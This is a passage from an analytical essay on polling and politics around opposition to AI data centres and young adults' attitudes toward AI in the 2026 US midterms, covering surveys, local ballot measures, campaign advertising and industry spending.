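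The Annenberg Public Policy Center found the same trend over a shorter period. Opposition to a local data centre rose 12 points among all adults between its spring and summer surveys. In a separate Gallup poll published in May, 71% of adults opposed having one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. The level of opposition depends on the question's wording and on whether people can give a neutral answer, but all five comparisons show changes in the same direction that are far larger than chance would explain.

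In Emerson's polls, most of the new opposition seems to have come from people who had not taken a side. Support for a local data centre fell six points, from 33% to 27%, while the share of voters who neither supported nor opposed one must have fallen from 25% to 10%. Many people had probably never thought about data centres until someone proposed one or a campaign reached them.

### Whether opposition to data centres is opposition to AI

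Alberto regards data centres as the physical form of a more abstract anxiety about AI. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), a Newsweek report on a discussion held a week after the midterms, gives some support to this view. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, described focus groups in which people called the buildings "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, thought wider worries about AI influenced how people saw the facilities, though he warned against dismissing their complaints about electricity and water as irrational.

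Other evidence suggests that much of the opposition to data centres stems from local concerns. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a Harvard analysis of why people support or oppose them. The expected effect on the community's quality of life mattered nearly three times as much as any other factor measured. Views about electricity prices initially seemed very important, but their link to support became about half as strong once the researchers accounted for pollution, jobs, growth and quality of life. People might react similarly to a large warehouse or a motorway.

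According to Alberto, Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in opposition to local data centres. But feelings about AI itself have changed much more among young adults than among older people. If data centres were the main reason young people became angry, they would probably oppose data centres more than their parents do.

The backlash story is therefore accurate about data centres and about young adults. McClain and Park found that young adults' concern about AI was rising. The story is less accurate about everyone else's opinion of AI. Pew found no more concern among all adults in 2026 than in 2023, and Annenberg found that expectations about AI's effect on the country held steady while opposition to data centres jumped.

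AI was unpopular by spring 2026. Nolan reports that in NBC's March poll, 26% of voters viewed it positively and 46% negatively, and only the Democratic Party and Iran did worse. NBC also found that 57% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the reverse. According to Alberto, negative views outnumbered positive ones by 44 points among voters aged 18 to 34, compared with 20 points among all voters. If about 200 of the 1,000 people polled were that young, the margin of error on the 44 points would be roughly 12 points, so the gap between young voters and the rest is probably real but its size is uncertain. A single poll also can't establish a backlash, which implies that people liked AI better before.

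### How much voters cared

An issue can be unpopular without affecting how people vote. To Vima reports that Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, tracked 39 political issues and found that AI had gained importance fastest over the previous year but still ranked behind the economy, immigration and foreign policy.

By the midterms, pollsters seemed to disagree about how much AI mattered to voters. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cites an October NBC poll in which 3% of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country. Buchanan said AI came last in his post-election poll, with 1% naming it as what drove their vote. But in exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major or crucial factor.

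Most of this difference comes from the questions asked. NBC and Cygnal reported the share of voters who put the issue first, so a voter whose main worry was her electricity bill would have chosen the cost of living. In the exit poll she could also call data centres a major factor, perhaps because she blamed them for the bill. People can also call many issues "major" when a pollster names them one at a time. Many voters had data centres as a secondary concern, but very few put them first.

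Even an issue described as a "major factor" may not change anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and those who did still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Local ballots let people vote directly on data centres. Mills reports that the side against development won 40 of 41 contests on November 3. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected a proposed review requirement. Reason, writing the day after the election, counted two exceptions. Data centres were already controversial enough in these places to reach the ballot, so they are not a fair sample of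 the country. The result is still remarkable, and Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

### The midterm campaign

By late August, candidates in both parties were running advertisements against data centres, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Associated Press report *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (Levy, 2026) describes how the opposition led President Trump to defend the industry.

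Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. It puts the spending at about $60 million, or about $440,000 per race. Tech Oversight campaigns against large technology companies and wants Democrats to keep using the message. It argues that campaigns test messages before they pay for advertising, so the number of races is evidence that the message works.

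The midterm results don't settle whether the AI backlash helped Democrats. They won control of Congress, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits part of their success to anger over data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, all long held by Republicans. But Republicans were unpopular for many other reasons. Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, also cites an analysis in which Democrats who focused their advertising on data centres did worse than those who didn't.

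That comparison is weak too, because campaigns may have used the message most in difficult races. Reason suggests another explanation: candidates in both parties had turned against data centres, so voters could no longer tell them apart on the issue. The governors' races fit this. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, lost and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, won, though Mills reports that both had grown more sceptical of data centres before election day.

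The Gen Z survey seems to have played little part in any of this. Tech Oversight's list of campaign themes includes living costs, political donations, health insurance and the protection of children, but not young people's feelings about AI. The survey would have been awkward to use in a campaign because Gallup reported no results by party and asked nothing about regulation, and some respondents were too young to vote. Its main political use was in commentary, such as the Brookings argument for binding protections.

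### How AI companies responded

AI companies and their investors responded to the backlash as a whole rather than to this survey. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told The Wall Street Journal that people who predict disaster, lingering anger at social media companies and negative news coverage had damaged public opinion of AI. He said the industry needed to make a better case for its benefits. His point about social media matches one of the explanations for young people's anger, but making a better case for AI would do little to help those who cannot find a job.

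Nolan puts some of the blame on AI companies, whose executives spent years warning that AI could cause mass unemployment or human extinction. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, made a similar complaint in the Newsweek discussion. Both explanations can be partly right, since journalists who report frightening predictions are often quoting the people who build AI.

The industry also spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a network of political groups backed by technology investors and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, announced about $100 million in funding in August 2025 and supported candidates in both parties. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported in October that AI groups were changing tactics because of opposition from both left and right. Most of the Republicans these groups backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet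 lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Republicans did badly almost everywhere that year, so the losses are not good evidence that the money hurt those candidates.

The concerns closest to Hrynowski's theory came from young workers and students. Mamo said that younger union members in Michigan feared spending years training, and going into debt for it, only for AI to eliminate the jobs. Persily had heard similar worries from Stanford students, including skilled programmers. These are two men's impressions, so they cannot show how common the fear is. When the moderator asked how politicians should respond, Mamo mentioned job training and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI, but said that such rules would be hard to enforce and that he did not think anyone had "a robust policy response" yet.
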